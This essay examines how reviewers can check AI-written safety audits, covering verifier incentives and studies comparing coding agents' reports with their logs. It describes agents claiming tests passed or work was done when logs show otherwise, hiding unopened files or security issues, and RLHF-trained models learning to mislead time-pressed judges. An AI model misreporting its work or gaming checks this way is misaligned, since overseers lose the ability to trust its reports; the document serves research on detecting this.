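Rules about what a report must contain do little good if the auditor has a reason to go easy on the company. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* identifies the nonprofit Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, argues that independent verifiers working to government standards could separate questions of fact from political choices about what to forbid. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar scheme. The government would set the outcomes AI systems must meet and license private organisations to check that the systems meet them. Developers who opted in would gain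 some protection from liability. Competition should push the verifiers to find better ways of measuring safety, and those that failed to ensure the outcomes could lose their licences.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects verifiers to compete on speed and cost because the developer picks and pays them. He compares them to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans and could go to a more compliant competitor if one withheld the top rating. Penalties for lenient ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business immediately.

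Scholl takes little reassurance from the threat of a ruined reputation. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited. But governments now hesitate to let another large accounting firm fail, and the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Customers may not insist on strictness either. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code, but a company that buys an AI system may prefer light checks and more features, because other people would bear much of the harm.

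The comparison shows how such a market can fail, although it doesn't measure how lenient AI auditors are. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* provides more direct evidence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told the station that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Her account is second-hand, but it is consistent with what METR has disclosed about its dependence on developers.

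SB 813 addresses part of Scholl's objection. A developer can't pay a verifier extra for a favourable result, and in a lawsuit over harm, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is much weaker than a shield against liability. But the developer can still hire a different verifier next year, so a strict verifier risks losing future work even though its current fee is safe.

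Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition meant to improve the tests. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to use several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and choose evaluators who keep full editorial control. With several groups, readers could at least compare conflicting reports when one auditor was too lenient.

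People also disagree about whether audits should be compulsory. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy the law. Both could be right if the law specified the work in detail, but methods of testing AI change quickly, so a detailed rule could soon be out of date.

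Auditing agents could make lenient audits cheaper and harder to detect. A firm competing on price has a reason to let an agent run the tests and write the report, so that it can pay people for fewer hours of reading transcripts. It also doesn't need to falsify anything, because it could choose scenarios that are unlikely to reveal many problems and report the results accurately.

### How people say they judge reports

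Staufer and colleagues also interviewed 10 experts, including people who design evaluations, write reports and study policy. Three said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and impressions of their work. Two said that policymakers often read reports only for the main points because they lack time and technical knowledge. The readers with the most power over a model may therefore never reach the section on limitations.

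It is harder to judge a report by reputation when an AI system wrote it. A reviewer who trusts a laboratory or a well-known evaluator may also trust whatever its agent produces, although the name gives little information about who checked the draft. The agent's own track record would be more relevant, but the audit card, ISED's guidance and AB 1405 don't specifically require it.

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, use AI tools to find and summarise literature. The participants thought aloud as they worked, for 60 to 90 minutes. Seven complained that the tools sounded confident whether or not a clear answer existed, which made it harder to see which statements needed checking.

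All 15 participants used social cues to decide what to believe. They trusted papers by authors they already knew, and otherwise looked at citation counts, the journal and the rigour of the methods. Eight rechecked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. One judged plots by comparing their data points and error bars with those in her own projects. Another pointed out that a real citation can be irrelevant to the subject. A reviewer who only confirms that a cited transcript exists may miss the same fault in a safety report.

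Ten of the 15 researchers used the tools only for low-stakes tasks, such as getting an overview of a field. Reviewers of safety reports can't always do that, because they may be deciding whether to release a model. They may also know less about the tests than the researchers knew about their fields, which would give them less to compare the report against.

Gautam and Choi did not plant errors in the material, so their counts measure how many people rechecked something, not how many mistakes they caught. The interviews are even less direct evidence of how reviewers decide. A red-teamer who told Ji and Shea-Blymyer that the threat model is essential might still accept a polished report without one. Testing this would require an experiment that gives reviewers different versions of the same report.

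## What agents' reports contain when compared with their logs

Researchers have compared thousands of self-reports from coding agents with the logs of what the agents did, but nobody seems to have done this on a similar scale for AI-run safety audits. Auditing agents also call tools and then summarise the results, so they could make many of the same mistakes. A developer can check a coding agent's program by running it, but the reader of a safety report often has nothing to run.

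### How much the reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. For each session, the researchers compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its self-report.

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

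Om(L, R) = 1 − |{a ∈ L : some claim c ∈ R matches a}| ÷ |L|

Here L is the log, R is the report, a is an action, c is a claim, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". If an agent took 50 actions and its report refers to 5 of them, omission is 1 − 5/50, or 0.90. Mean omission across the 5,115 sessions with usable records was 0.906, so the average report referred to fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions.

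The high omission rate is less alarming than it sounds, because each claim in a report could match only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so even a flawless report of that length would leave out 55 actions, an omission rate of 0.93.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to rebuild the log as a list of action types, such as reading, writing or executing. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of logged actions that the list included. The mean score was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect list. Length explains much of this low score too, because a model that listed six of 59 logged actions and made no mistakes would score only 0.18.

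A report can therefore be accurate even if it is short. Readers don't need a list of every tool call in 2,100 conversations, and a good summary leaves out nearly everything. It fails only if it omits something that would change the reader's decision, as the agent's summary did in the saboteur audit. Omission is also a poor warning sign, because the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

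*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether the missing information mattered. A model wrote questions about what had happened in each of 37 coding tasks, including failures, risks and decisions. Another model answered the same 4,799 questions from the agent's reports and then from the full record, getting 52.0% right from the reports and 92.7% from the record. In the 30 tasks where the agent's fix passed hidden tests, the gap at the end was still about 35 percentage points.

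In one task, an agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, noticed that its fix could cause a server error on some sites when a user changed their password and then returned on another device. Its reports never mentioned this risk. When asked about such facts, agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A reviewer can therefore learn a good deal by questioning the agent, but has to know what to ask, and the answers are still self-reports.

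Two people examined a sample of the facts that the model could not recover from the reports. One attributed 55% of the gap, and the other 59%, to things the agent had mentioned in too little detail. They attributed most of the rest to things it had not mentioned at all. Adding a bare mention to a report made no measurable difference to accuracy, but adding evidence from the record raised accuracy by about 19 points over the bare mention. In a safety report, "some scenarios were unrealistic" would be a bare mention. The reader also needs to know which scenarios, how many there were and whether their scores count towards the average.

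Models wrote the questions, so some may have concerned details no supervisor would care about. The gap was still 36 points on 125 questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision.

### Drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suspected that agents which abandon a plan may still describe the work as if they had followed it. They measured departure from the plan as the share of planned steps that do not appear in the log in the planned order. They then calculated a drift index for the report:

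drift = share of reported steps found in order in the plan − share found in order in the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, then skips the tests but reports all three steps. All three reported steps are in the plan and two are in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive index means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log.

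Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose by 0.771 on average from sessions where the agent followed its whole plan to sessions where it followed none of it. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the sessions identically, was 0.548.

Part of this relationship is built into the measures. The index can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the log contains the whole plan in order, any steps the report shares with the plan are also in the log. The index would therefore probably rise somewhat even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports. Controlling for the length of the three records hardly changed the result, but it doesn't remove this limit. Researchers could estimate the size of the effect by swapping reports between sessions and measuring how much of the rise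 remains.

The finding still suggests an easy check. A reviewer who has the plan can look for planned steps that are missing from the log and see whether the agent reported them anyway. If an auditing agent planned 700 scenarios and ran 640, the reviewer should check which number appears in the report.

### Claims that the records do not support

Some reports contained claims that the logs did not support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after only searching the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of a project, but its log ended with a command that only displays the state of the files. A third said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code) when it had only inspected earlier test results and some files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the agents may well have believed these claims.

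They also tried to count such claims, using an AI adjudicator for those that simple rules could not match to the log. To check the adjudicator, they hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. The adjudicator had marked 67% of these claims as supported, but they marked only 36%. The two sets of verdicts agreed on 56% of the claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185.

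Most of the adjudicator's errors favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the hand coding rejected, and rejected only 7 that the hand coding accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the adjudicator's count. The 36% covers only claims that the rules had failed to match, so it isn't a general accuracy rate.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer count from the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared 435 randomly sampled reports with the records, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what the records established, but not merely because the agent had skipped a test. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. The published error rates for their automated detector imply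 that about one in five individual claims was unfaithful.

They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed its code to the wrong repository. Another reported that a new version was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the old one. A reviewer who confirmed only that the check took place would have accepted the false claim. A safety report could mislead reviewers in the same way if an agent cited genuine results from an earlier version of the model.

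*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions, including most of the collection used in the other two studies. An AI model searched for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, usually a premature claim of success. Two experts reviewed 200 episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

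Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems with agents between February 2025 and April 2026, although problems became rarer overall. The increase in share is uncertain because it was not statistically significant when they analyzed agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately.

The 22.58% is a share of visible problems, not of reports, and it excludes any false claim that the developer missed or corrected without comment. Of the problems that were solved within the sessions, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3%. A false claim in a safety report might therefore go uncorrected unless a reader finds a reason to challenge it.

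### Evidence from review and security tasks

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) covers work closer to that of an auditing agent. The researchers asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, in tasks that included a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether to release a payments service. All the files fitted within each model's context window. The researchers used the tool calls to determine which files the agents had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

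In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. An AI judge classified the wording of the reports, but the file counts did not depend on the judge.

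An analysis agent may report that it read all 2,100 transcripts of an audit. A reviewer can check this with a short script that counts how many transcripts the agent opened. The count would reveal unopened transcripts, but not careless reading of the others.

Agents can also leave out a security problem they caused. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a planted file could run in place of a legitimate software component. The planted code ran in 62 trials, but the agent's final report mentioned the security issue in only 13 of them. In some of those reports, the agent denied that the code had run, but independent file-system logs showed that it had.

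An agent can also make a false report after honestly checking its work. *Incident-Arena* (2026) had agents repair a database while an outside process broke it again about once a second. Eleven of 17 agents reported that they had fixed the fault, each having seen a test succeed before the fault returned. On the ordinary version of the task, all 17 repaired the fault and reported it correctly. A log would confirm the successful test, so the reviewer would also have to judge whether one test was enough.

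Reports of failure may deserve more trust than reports of success, because an agent seldom has much to gain from inventing a failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents built or improved other agents, and the researchers compared the agents' final reports with the records. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure did. The sample is small, though. Even if 13% of such reports were wrong, a sample of 21 would contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time.

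Agents don't overclaim on every task. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small coding jobs with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs each, most configurations never once took the shortcut while reporting the job as done. The jobs were much smaller than a safety audit, and the scoring relied on counts and fixed lists of phrases, so the result doesn't show how these agents would report on longer work.

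### Linking claims to evidence

Instead of measuring the problem, some researchers have built tools that show where each claim comes from. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe one that turns a session into a map of claims and evidence. It is unrelated to the outside ledger that Dai and colleagues built to detect altered records. It works as follows:

1. Small scripts run at points such as the start of the session and before and after tool calls. They copy the transcript without changing it.
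2. Ordinary software sorts the transcript into messages, tool calls, results and other entries, each with a link to the original. It flags entries it doesn't recognise instead of dropping them.
3. A second AI agent, the tracer, groups related entries into pieces of evidence, such as a command and its output. It also identifies files, tables and plots that a reviewer could open.
4. The tracer groups the evidence into phases, such as inspection, checking and the final claim, and adds labelled links. A command "produces" a table, for example, and a result "supports" a claim.
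5. The reviewer starts from a claim, follows the links back to the evidence and opens the original entries.

Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two tasks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, Codex analysed air-quality measurements. LEDGER's map connected Codex's findings to the tables and plot behind them, and showed that Codex had repaired its first script after it failed. In the other, Codex added a function to a software library and reported one passing test run. The map showed that an earlier run had tested the main behaviour and a later one had tested an added safeguard.

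The tool's developers ran these demonstrations without recruiting reviewers or planting false claims, so the results don't show whether LEDGER helps anyone catch an error. Kim and colleagues also warn that the tracer's groups and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A "supports" link is an AI system's opinion that the evidence backs a claim, which is the kind of judgement Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's adjudicator often got wrong. Using the link to find the evidence is safer than treating it as a verdict.

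In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to record the source of each claim as it writes. The model uses tools such as text recognition and web search to answer questions about images. For each sentence, it records the tool call it relied on, the relevant part of the result, and whether the sentence quotes that result, condenses it or draws an inference from it. A verifier checks that the record is complete, that the tool call happened, that the cited evidence is authentic and that it supports the sentence. During the final stage of training, the model received no reward for a correct answer if any of its records failed these checks.

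On 2,550 test questions, the model answered 78.23% correctly, compared with 70.94% for the same base model trained to use tools without recording provenance. It also scored 93.61% for traceability, although AI judges helped assess this. Yu and colleagues point out that a valid record doesn't prove the model used the evidence it cited.

Their method works better for sentences about one tool result than for the broad claims in a safety report. The agent can support "The model disabled the monitor in run 412" by citing a single action, but to support "The model never disabled a monitor" it would have to cite the complete list of runs and the check it applied to each. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes attaching evidence and a verification record to each scientific claim, which could include that list and those checks.

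Other tools check reports against the record automatically. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the agent's report, the earlier record of its work and guidance based on the errors they had found. The model picks out the checkable claims, compares each one with the record and returns a verdict with the evidence. On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When Yang and colleagues simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

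FaithDetector did much better than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's adjudicator, but it used a different model and was tested on a broader mix of claims. The test sessions also came from the same collection as the error types, so FaithDetector may be less accurate on safety reports. Anyone adapting it would probably need to add errors specific to audits, such as counting a crashed run as a resisted attack.

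*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) combines ten scores from a record into one trust score out of 100. One of the ten measures whether the agent accurately reported what its tools returned. An agent that found a $5,000 fare and reported $1,000 would score badly. But this measure counts for only 8% of the total, so an agent could get zero on it and still receive 92 overall. *AgentAudit* therefore caps the total at 30 if the agent does very badly on this measure, on security or on keeping to the expected course of action.

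Nag and colleagues tested the system on five models and nine tasks, using one of the five models as the judge. They have not yet calibrated the weights that determine the total score, so readers of such an audit should look at the separate scores and the evidence behind them.

### Taking a red-team finding apart

If an auditing agent reports "200 attacks run, 3 succeeded, none after the fix", a reviewer needs different records to check its claims about actions, counts and outcomes.

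| Claim | Kind | Record that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked the model | Action | Log of calls to the model, preferably the provider's copy | Some calls may have failed before the model replied |
| It ran 200 attacks | Count | List of runs and the rule for counting them | The 200 may be 20 attacks repeated ten times |
| Three succeeded | Count and outcome | The scoring rule, all three transcripts and a random sample of the other 197 | The judge may have missed other successes |
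| Someone applied a fix | Action | Dated record of the change and a fingerprint of the new version | The change may not be in the version on sale |
| No attack succeeded afterwards | Outcome | List and transcripts of the later attacks, with the version tested | The agent may have repeated only a few attacks |

The reviewer should first ask what counts as an attack. If 40 of the 200 calls crashed before the model replied, the success rate was 3 out of 160, or 1.9%, rather than 1.5%.

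The reviewer can easily check the three reported successes by reading their transcripts. Checking the 197 reported failures takes more work. If the reviewer reads 30 of them at random and finds no missed successes, there could still be about 17 among the 197, since a sample of 30 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Even after confirming the three reported successes, the reviewer couldn't rule out a total of 20 successes.

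"None after the fix" sounds reassuring, but it means little without the number of attacks run afterwards. If the fix did nothing and each attack still had a 1.5% chance of success, an agent that ran 50 attacks would see no successes about 47% of the time, and one that ran 200 would see none about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that all attacks are equally likely to work, which is rarely true, so it is also worth repeating the three successful ones many times. If each works half the time, repeating each once would produce three failures 12.5% of the time even without a fix.

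The later runs must also use the version that the developer plans to release. Otherwise the agent could repeat the mistake of the coding agent that cited a health check on old software. The agent should also try reworded versions of the three attacks, because if the fix only blocks their exact wording, repeating them would make the fix look better than it is.

A more useful finding would be "We sent 200 different attacks to version A, and 3 succeeded. We sent the same 200 to version B, plus 20 rewordings of each successful attack, and none succeeded." If the report included the scoring rule and a list of runs, a reviewer could trace each number to its transcripts and count the 260 attacks on version B.

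## Experiments on authorship labels, fluency, citations and tone

When a finding rests on 260 attacks, few reviewers will trace them all back to their transcripts. Most will first notice who wrote the report, how long it is, how many sources it cites and how sure it sounds, and these cues may determine how much they check. No published experiment seems to have varied such cues in AI-generated safety reports and asked auditors, red-teamers or regulators to rate the reports. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 auditors AI-written audits of the research they were examining, but measured whether the auditors detected sabotage, not whether they believed the AI-written audits.

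The evidence therefore comes from other readers, mainly financial auditors and members of the public. In most of these experiments, everyone read the same content and only the cue differed, so the cue must have caused any change in trust. But few researchers also varied whether the content was correct, so most of the results don't show whether the cue made readers' judgments more accurate.

People who audit AI systems say they want better evidence than surface cues. Practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) wanted to know how reliable an auditing tool's detector was and whether its scenarios reflected current attack techniques. But these stated preferences don't show what would sway them in practice.

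### Labels that name an AI author

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults. The test material was Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw the text labeled as AI-generated, while others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. Both groups rated it on five seven-point scales, including accuracy and completeness. On average, the AI label lowered trust and made people less willing to share the answer. Because both groups read the same answers, the comparison can't show whether the lower trust was a mistake or sensible caution.

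Participants who had a college degree, had worked in technology or often used generative AI trusted the AI-labelled answers more than other participants did. Staff at an AI laboratory fit that description, so an AI label may reduce their trust less than it reduces the public's on average.

A label can also damage trust in the person behind the text. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied how people judge someone who discloses using AI, in tasks ranging from communications to analytics and art. Trust in that person fell in all 13 experiments, which involved more than 5,000 participants (Eller College of Management, *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*). Schilke and Reimann found that neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of trust, which was smaller but still present among people who liked technology and thought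 AI accurate. Similarly, a client might think less of the firm that signed a safety report after learning that an agent drafted it.

Other studies have found no consistent penalty. In Antoniou's online experiment, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), people evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had produced them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a study of news readers, found that only some disclosures of AI use lowered trust. Antoniou's results may differ from Schilke and Reimann's partly because Antoniou's participants were assessing an answer in front of them, whereas Schilke and Reimann's were judging a person. That can't explain all of the difference between studies, because Li and Aral's participants also had the text in front of them.

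If disclosing an agent's part in a report sometimes lowers trust, evaluators have a reason not to disclose it, and neither ISED's guidance nor California's AB 1405 requires them to. But in an article published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann warn that trust falls even further if someone else later exposes the use of AI.

Readers are unlikely to notice for themselves that AI wrote or altered a text. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, asked 214 people to judge whether AI had altered LinkedIn posts. The participants recognised only 43% of the altered posts, and when they were unsure, they tended to assume that a human had written the post. Reviewers may likewise assume that a person wrote an unlabelled safety report. A human name on a report used to mean that someone had at least written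 its sentences, and so had probably looked at some of the evidence, but it no longer guarantees either.

### How financial auditors treat an AI specialist

Financial auditors are closer to reviewers of safety reports, because they weigh technical evidence and must decide whether to challenge a company. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found that auditors challenged a client less when evidence contradicting the client came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail.

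The 170 participants worked for the four largest accounting firms and had about four years' experience on average. Each read a case in which a bank appeared to have set aside too little for bad loans, which would overstate its earnings by $28 million. The warning came from the auditor's own firm. Half the cases attributed it to human valuation specialists and half to an AI system, but the method, the findings and the firm's endorsement were the same. The bank stood by its figures.

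The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property securing the loans. In one version the bank applied detailed market data uniformly, and in the other it relied on its staff's judgement. Participants then proposed an adjustment to the bank's figures. A larger adjustment meant they had relied more on their own firm's specialist.

| How the bank valued the property | Average adjustment, human specialist | Average adjustment, AI system |
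|---|---|---|
| Market data | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |
| Staff judgement | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |

When the bank used market data, auditors proposed adjustments that were 43% smaller if the warning came from the AI system rather than a human. When the bank relied on staff judgement, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The figures based on market data were just as open to bias, because the bank had used only the two most aggressive of three property price indices. But the method looked more objective, and auditors gave this more weight when the evidence against the bank's figures came from the AI system.

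Something similar could happen in a safety audit. If an auditing agent correctly reports that a model disabled a monitor, and the developer responds with a tidy table of its own tests, the reviewer might dismiss the warning more readily than if a human colleague had raised it. The AI label would then have made the reviewer too doubtful of a true finding.

However, the result depends on excluding 29 people who misremembered who the specialist was or how the bank had made its estimate. With all of them included, the extra effect of the bank's method was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). Only 4% of the participants had ever worked with an AI system on an audit, so auditors who now use one every week might react differently. The case also had no objectively correct adjustment, so the experiment doesn't show which group judged better.

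A more detailed report may weaken the effect of the label. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) gave 98 audit managers a similar $28 million dispute, this time over a reserve for insurance claims. The specialist's memo explained its method and assumptions either briefly or thoroughly. With the brief memo, managers proposed smaller adjustments when the specialist was an AI system than when it was a human. With the thorough memo, they relied more on the AI and less on the human, so the two had about the same influence.

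Managers relied more on the AI and less on the human specialist when they read the more detailed version. They had apparently been crediting the human with expertise that the brief memo did not demonstrate, and they became more critical once they could see the assumptions. This supports red-teamers' request for reports that set out their threat model and scenarios, which give the reviewer something to assess besides the author. However, an agent can describe in detail a test it never ran. The experiment also doesn't show that detail helps managers reject a bad report, because the underlying evidence was the same in every version.

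According to Gies College of Business (2025), Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford found that how a firm describes its AI system's adaptability influences how much people rely on the system. A reviewer who reads that an auditing agent "learns from every audit" should therefore ask how that learning has affected its error rate.

### Citations that nobody opens

Li and Aral also added reference links to some of the AI answers. The links raised trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was stronger among participants with less education. Reviewers of safety reports are mostly well educated, so the effect may be weaker for them, although they too would have to open a link to know whether it is valid.

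In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask a website ten questions of their own. The website returned ChatGPT's answers, cut to at most three sentences, with zero, one or five citations each. The citations were relevant search results for some participants and random links taken from earlier participants' questions for others.

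People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy on a scale from 1 to 10, even when the citations were random. Answers with five citations were rated no higher than answers with one. The effect was small, as the published test statistic implies that the number of citations explained about 0.7% of the variation in ratings. The test also treated about 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

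Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that random citations produced less trust than relevant ones. Both appeared as numbers in square brackets, and readers could tell them apart only by hovering over them to see the web address, so the difference probably came from readers who did this.

Participants checked the citations of only 193 out of 1,976 answers (9.8%), although checking only required moving the mouse. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never checked one. Those who checked gave lower ratings. The links may have disappointed them, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. An experiment that required some people to check and prevented others from doing so could distinguish between these explanations.

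About half of the researchers in Gautam and Choi's study rechecked citations by hand, but they needed the literature for their own work. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study earned two dollars and had no use for the answers, so they probably checked less than a safety reviewer would.

Before language models, a writer usually had to find a source to cite it, so a long list of references was some evidence of work. An AI system can now attach a transcript number to every sentence of a report, whether or not the transcript supports it. The citations are still useful to a reviewer who opens them, because they show where to look. A reviewer with little time could open ten citations at random and ignore the total number.

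Approval from other readers can work the same way. Li and Aral told some participants what share of users had found an answer helpful, but picked the percentage at random. High percentages raised trust and low ones reduced it. Several people often read a safety report in turn, and a colleague's approval after a quick skim could reassure later readers.

### Writing that wins approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether readers were right, which makes its experiment more informative than those that measured only trust. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so if people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to produce it.

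In the main task, 35 people judged a model's answers to questions about long passages. They saw the passage, two possible answers, the model's choice and its argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and did not know whether the model had been trained with RLHF. The researchers had reliable answers from people who had no time limit.

Training the model made people approve its answers more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points, but hardly changed how often it was right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. With a second training method, based on general preferences between chatbots' replies, the share they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to give consistent arguments for false conclusions.

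The same thing happened with computer programs, although the ten student programmers who judged them had ten minutes each and could run the code. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In a pilot study, they had mostly tested programs with two or three simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed the kind of test the programmers used. An auditing agent trained on reviewers' approval could similarly learn which parts of a report they check. Because people also missed more errors after the model was trained, a spot check that found no errors in such a report would be weaker evidence that its error rate was low.

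The time limit probably mattered a lot. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,800 words. Few people can read that in three minutes, let alone weigh an argument about it, so participants had to rely on what the model wrote. Sam Bowman was also short of time in the saboteur audit, but he could choose which transcripts to open and didn't have to weigh an argument from the saboteurs' side.

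Wen and colleagues used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and current systems go through more varied training, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to a report written in 2026. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size. It requires only that training rewards approval and that readers can't catch every error.

Writing a clear, consistent argument used to take some understanding of the subject. Good writing never proved that the work was good, but readers could treat a muddled report as a warning sign. A model can now write a clear argument for either side of a question, so clarity no longer helps readers tell sound conclusions from unsound ones.

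### Sounding certain

Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive. Li and Aral tested whether people trust an AI answer more when they can see how confident the model is in each part. One version marked only low-confidence passages, in orange, and another also marked high-confidence passages, in green. Both versions lowered trust compared with unmarked text.

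The colours may have reminded readers that the answer could be wrong, so even green passages did not gain the trust designers would expect. Evaluators who honestly mark their weak findings could therefore make their report seem less reliable than one that states everything in the same firm tone, even though the marks help a reviewer decide what to check. However, the participants were members of the public reading short answers, and professional reviewers might welcome the marks.

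A confident tone has some value from a person whose reputation suffers if they are wrong. An auditing agent has no comparable reason to be careful, and it may use the same tone for a finding it checked twice and one it guessed. A stated probability is more useful because someone can later compare it with the truth. In the saboteur audit, Bowman gave a probability for each model, so his colleagues could score his confidence as well as his verdicts. An agent that did this over many audits with planted flaws would build a record that reviewers could use.

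### Length and formatting

The experiment with LinkedIn posts gives indirect evidence on length and layout. Joos and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's smaller Gemma 3, rewrite six posts from before 2020 using four different prompts. On average, the rewritten posts had 42% more words and 92% more paragraphs. Participants read original and rewritten posts without labels and rated them from 1 to 5.

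Rewriting the posts made almost no difference to trust. Rewritten posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to 0.125, so an average gain of more than about 0.125 points is unlikely. When asked what they had relied on, 96% of participants named the content, 61% the formatting and 26% the length.

This doesn't settle whether length matters. The models changed the wording, length and layout together, so a gain from one could have cancelled a loss from another. People also don't always know what influenced them. A post takes a minute to read, whereas a safety report may run to hundreds of pages and may impress readers because nobody can finish it. Length used to be a rough sign of effort because somebody had to write every page, but the models in this experiment made each post two-fifths longer on request.

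The average effect was close to zero, but the prompts differed. One prompt was an instruction to add an idea that was not in the original post. Readers rated the resulting versions 0.23 points more trustworthy than versions produced with a plain instruction to refine the post, but not significantly more trustworthy than the human originals. The model had made up the extra idea, and the original author had never checked it. In a safety report, the extra idea might be a claim that the agent repeated its tests with longer conversations. This would make the audit seem more thorough, and a reviewer could verify it only by looking for those conversations in the log.

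## Experiments on showing reviewers how the work was done

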